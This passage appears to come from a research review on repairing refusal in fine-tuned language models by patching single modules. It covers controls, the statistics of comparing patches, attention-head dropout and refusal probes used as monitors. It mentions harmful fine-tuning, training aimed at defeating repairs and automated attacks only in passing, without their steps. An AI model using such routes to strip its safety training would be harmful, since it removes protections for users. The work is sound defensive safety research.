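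A matched control shows whether a patch works because of the site or direction developers chose, or whether any change of the same size would have done the same. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested a repair for fine-tuned copies of Llama that kept only part of the weight change from fine-tuning, chosen using the difference between the original chat model and its base model. This also made the change much smaller, so the control shrank the whole change by the same amount without altering its direction. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the repair restored refusal on 80% to 96% of prompts and the control on 28% to 78%. After training designed to defeat a different repair, both restored it on 92% to 98%, so the choice of directions helped only in the first case.

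Finally, a patch needs to come with a way for developers to check that it still works, because they may otherwise assume that a repaired model has stayed repaired. The warning system tested on Llama missed most failed repairs. Until someone develops a better one, developers will have to rerun a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts after every change to the model.

### Standards that follow from other experiments

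Developers should test the kind of change they intend to release, because refusal can be easier to stop at a site than to restore there. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers. They told the model to answer in one run and to withhold the answer in the other, then copied activations between the runs. Copying one token position from the answering run brought back the withheld answer, but copying one position from the withholding run produced no refusals. Copying three positions at layer 16 made the model refuse in 84% of cases. When the model was told to give the wrong answer instead of refusing, one position was enough in both directions. The experiment doesn't show that a patch to one module must fail, because it varied the number of token positions, and a weight edit acts at every position.

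The developer also needs to tune the edit separately at each site, using prompts that aren't in the final test. Otherwise, a site may look better only because it suits one editing method, as the heads chosen by probes did in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

Comparing sites at equal over-refusal keeps a stronger edit from being mistaken for a better location. In another version of their experiment on Gemma-3-4B, Kasliwal and colleagues found that the model refused 82.0% of legal requests after they trained the lowest-scoring components, which served as the control, and 24.4% after they trained the highest-scoring ones. But the model also refused 37.6% of harmless prompts after the control training, compared with 2.8% after the other. Because over-refusal differed so much, these figures don't settle which site is better.

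Developers should locate refusal again after each round of training, even a short one, because the site they found earlier may have become a poor choice to edit. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), the refusal directions of three models drifted steadily during instruction tuning, and the largest shift came early, for example in the first pass through the data.

Tests should cover other languages and harm categories, because a patch that works for English requests about crime may not work for requests in Tamil or about weapons. Guo and colleagues list their reliance on English tests as a limitation. Categories don't always change together, so an average over all harmful prompts would hide differences between them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly available derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B with the official chat model. One derivative scored 5.7 points worse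 on general safety but 4.3 points better on refusing to help with cyberattacks. Another scored 14.2 points worse on general safety and 29.9 points worse on refusing to help with cyberattacks.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts after a patch at the located site and 70% after a patch at a control site. If the developer tests each patch on its own random sample of n prompts, then

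standard error of the difference = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n + 0.7 × 0.3 / n) = √(0.37 / n)

The standard error is how much the difference would typically vary between samples. With 50 prompts per patch, it is about 8.6 points. The 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors either way) then runs from roughly −7 to 27 points, so the control site could easily be just as good. With 500 prompts per patch, the standard error is about 2.7 points and the interval runs from 5 to 15, so the located site is clearly better on this measure.

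Using the same prompts for both patches makes the comparison more precise, because only the prompts on which they differ matter. Suppose that, out of 50 prompts, the model refuses 7 only with the located patch and 2 only with the control patch. The difference is again 10 points, but the standard error falls to

√(7 + 2 − (7 − 2)² / 50) / 50 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points

This is still too large to be conclusive. The prompts also have to be reasonably independent, because twenty rewordings of one request provide less information than twenty different requests.

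Measuring over-refusal also requires large samples. If a patched model refuses none of 50 harmless prompts, its true over-refusal rate could still be almost 6%. If it refuses none of 500, the upper limit is about 0.6%. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which testing more prompts would not reveal.

### The case for and against patching one module

Patches to one module can be efficient to run and easy to inspect. Kasliwal and colleagues' edited models need no extra computation per request, and a reviewer can list exactly which weights changed. Small patches can also be easy to undo. Han and Takahashi extract a safety direction once from an official chat model and turn it into an add-on that a company can attach to many derivatives and remove later. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B had lost an average of 4.9 points on safety. The add-on raised their safety scores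 by about 8.5 points, with little change in over-refusal or general ability.

Some evidence also suggests that restricted edits are more selective. Kasliwal and colleagues compared their restricted edit with weight steering, a similar method that doesn't confine the change to a circuit. Over-refusal exceeded 10% in about half of the 30 model-category combinations with weight steering, but in only one with the restricted edit. For requests about crime in Llama-3.2-3B, both methods produced about 80% refusal, while over-refusal was 37.4% with weight steering and 1.8% with the restricted edit. However, the researchers chose weight steering's settings by rules of thumb, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

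The main objection to patching one module is that other routes to a harmful answer may stay open. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss redundant pathways. Later training can also change the best place to patch. A reviewer can't tell from the changed weights alone which responses will change, and narrow tests can make a patch look more precise than it is.

Patches can also interfere with one another. In Gemma-3-4B, separate edits for sexual content and health advice produced refusal rates of 93.8% and 47.2%. When Kasliwal and colleagues merged the two edits, the rates fell to 82.2% and 39.6%. A developer who patches one fault at a time would have to retest earlier repairs after each new one.

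Adding refusal may also be the wrong repair. In Han and Takahashi's derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning had not lowered average safety, and the main problem was over-refusal. Their add-on still raised the safety scores, but the trade-off with over-refusal and general ability was sharper than in the Llama models.

### When to retrain or spread refusal instead

Retraining the whole model sometimes takes only a few examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with ten safety examples after a short round of fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single example fully restored refusal in five models without reducing their general usefulness. A developer who can train the model should therefore compare any patch with a brief round of safety training, scoring both on the same harmful and harmless prompts.

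Retraining makes more sense than a patch when the model doesn't recognise the harm, or when the faults span many categories or languages. A patch is more attractive when the fault is narrow and urgent, or when the developer can't afford to train and retest the whole model.

A developer might also want refusal to depend on more components, so that disrupting a few of them doesn't stop it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, do this with attention-head dropout. They collected a model's responses to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of harmless ones, then trained the model on them. During training on the harmful instructions, they switched off each attention head with a probability of 0.5, in every layer, and doubled the output of the remaining heads to compensate. The model therefore had to learn to refuse with many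 different combinations of heads. All heads stayed on for the harmless instructions:

loss = 0.2 × (loss on harmful instructions with dropout) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless instructions without dropout)

After training, refusal depended on more attention heads. Huang and colleagues tested four chat models against four automated attacks. Before training, the attacks produced harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time. Afterward, the rate was 0% to 2% in Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Qwen model, and 1% to 21% in Qwen2. Over-refusal rose by 2 points in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models. No score on seven tests of general ability fell by more than 2.5 points.

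These are large gains with few side effects, but Huang and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals. Without a model trained on the same examples with every head switched on, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropout and how much from the extra safety training. If dropout does spread refusal across heads, there is also less reason to look for a single module to repair later.

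### Uses of location other than repair

A site can be useful for monitoring even if it is a poor place to edit. A monitor only has to read a signal and raise an alarm, so developers should judge it by how much harm it catches and how many false alarms it raises on new prompts. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, resetting a probe's threshold in damaged copies of Llama raised the probe's accuracy on unseen prompts from 60% to 71%, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. That is still too low to rely on the probe alone. A signal can also be readable without affecting the response. Liu and colleagues could read the withheld answer from the activations every time, although the model never gave it.

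Knowing where refusal is located can also help a developer diagnose whether a model failed to detect a harmful request or detected it and still answered. If a probe still detects harmful requests well in a damaged model, the developer has reason to look for the fault in the processing that follows detection. This result doesn't show that the safety training survived, because probes do almost as well on base models, which haven't had that training.

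Attribution can shorten the list of sites to try, as it did in Sarvam-30B. A developer should also try a few low-scoring sites, since training Gemma's lowest-scoring components changed refusal too.
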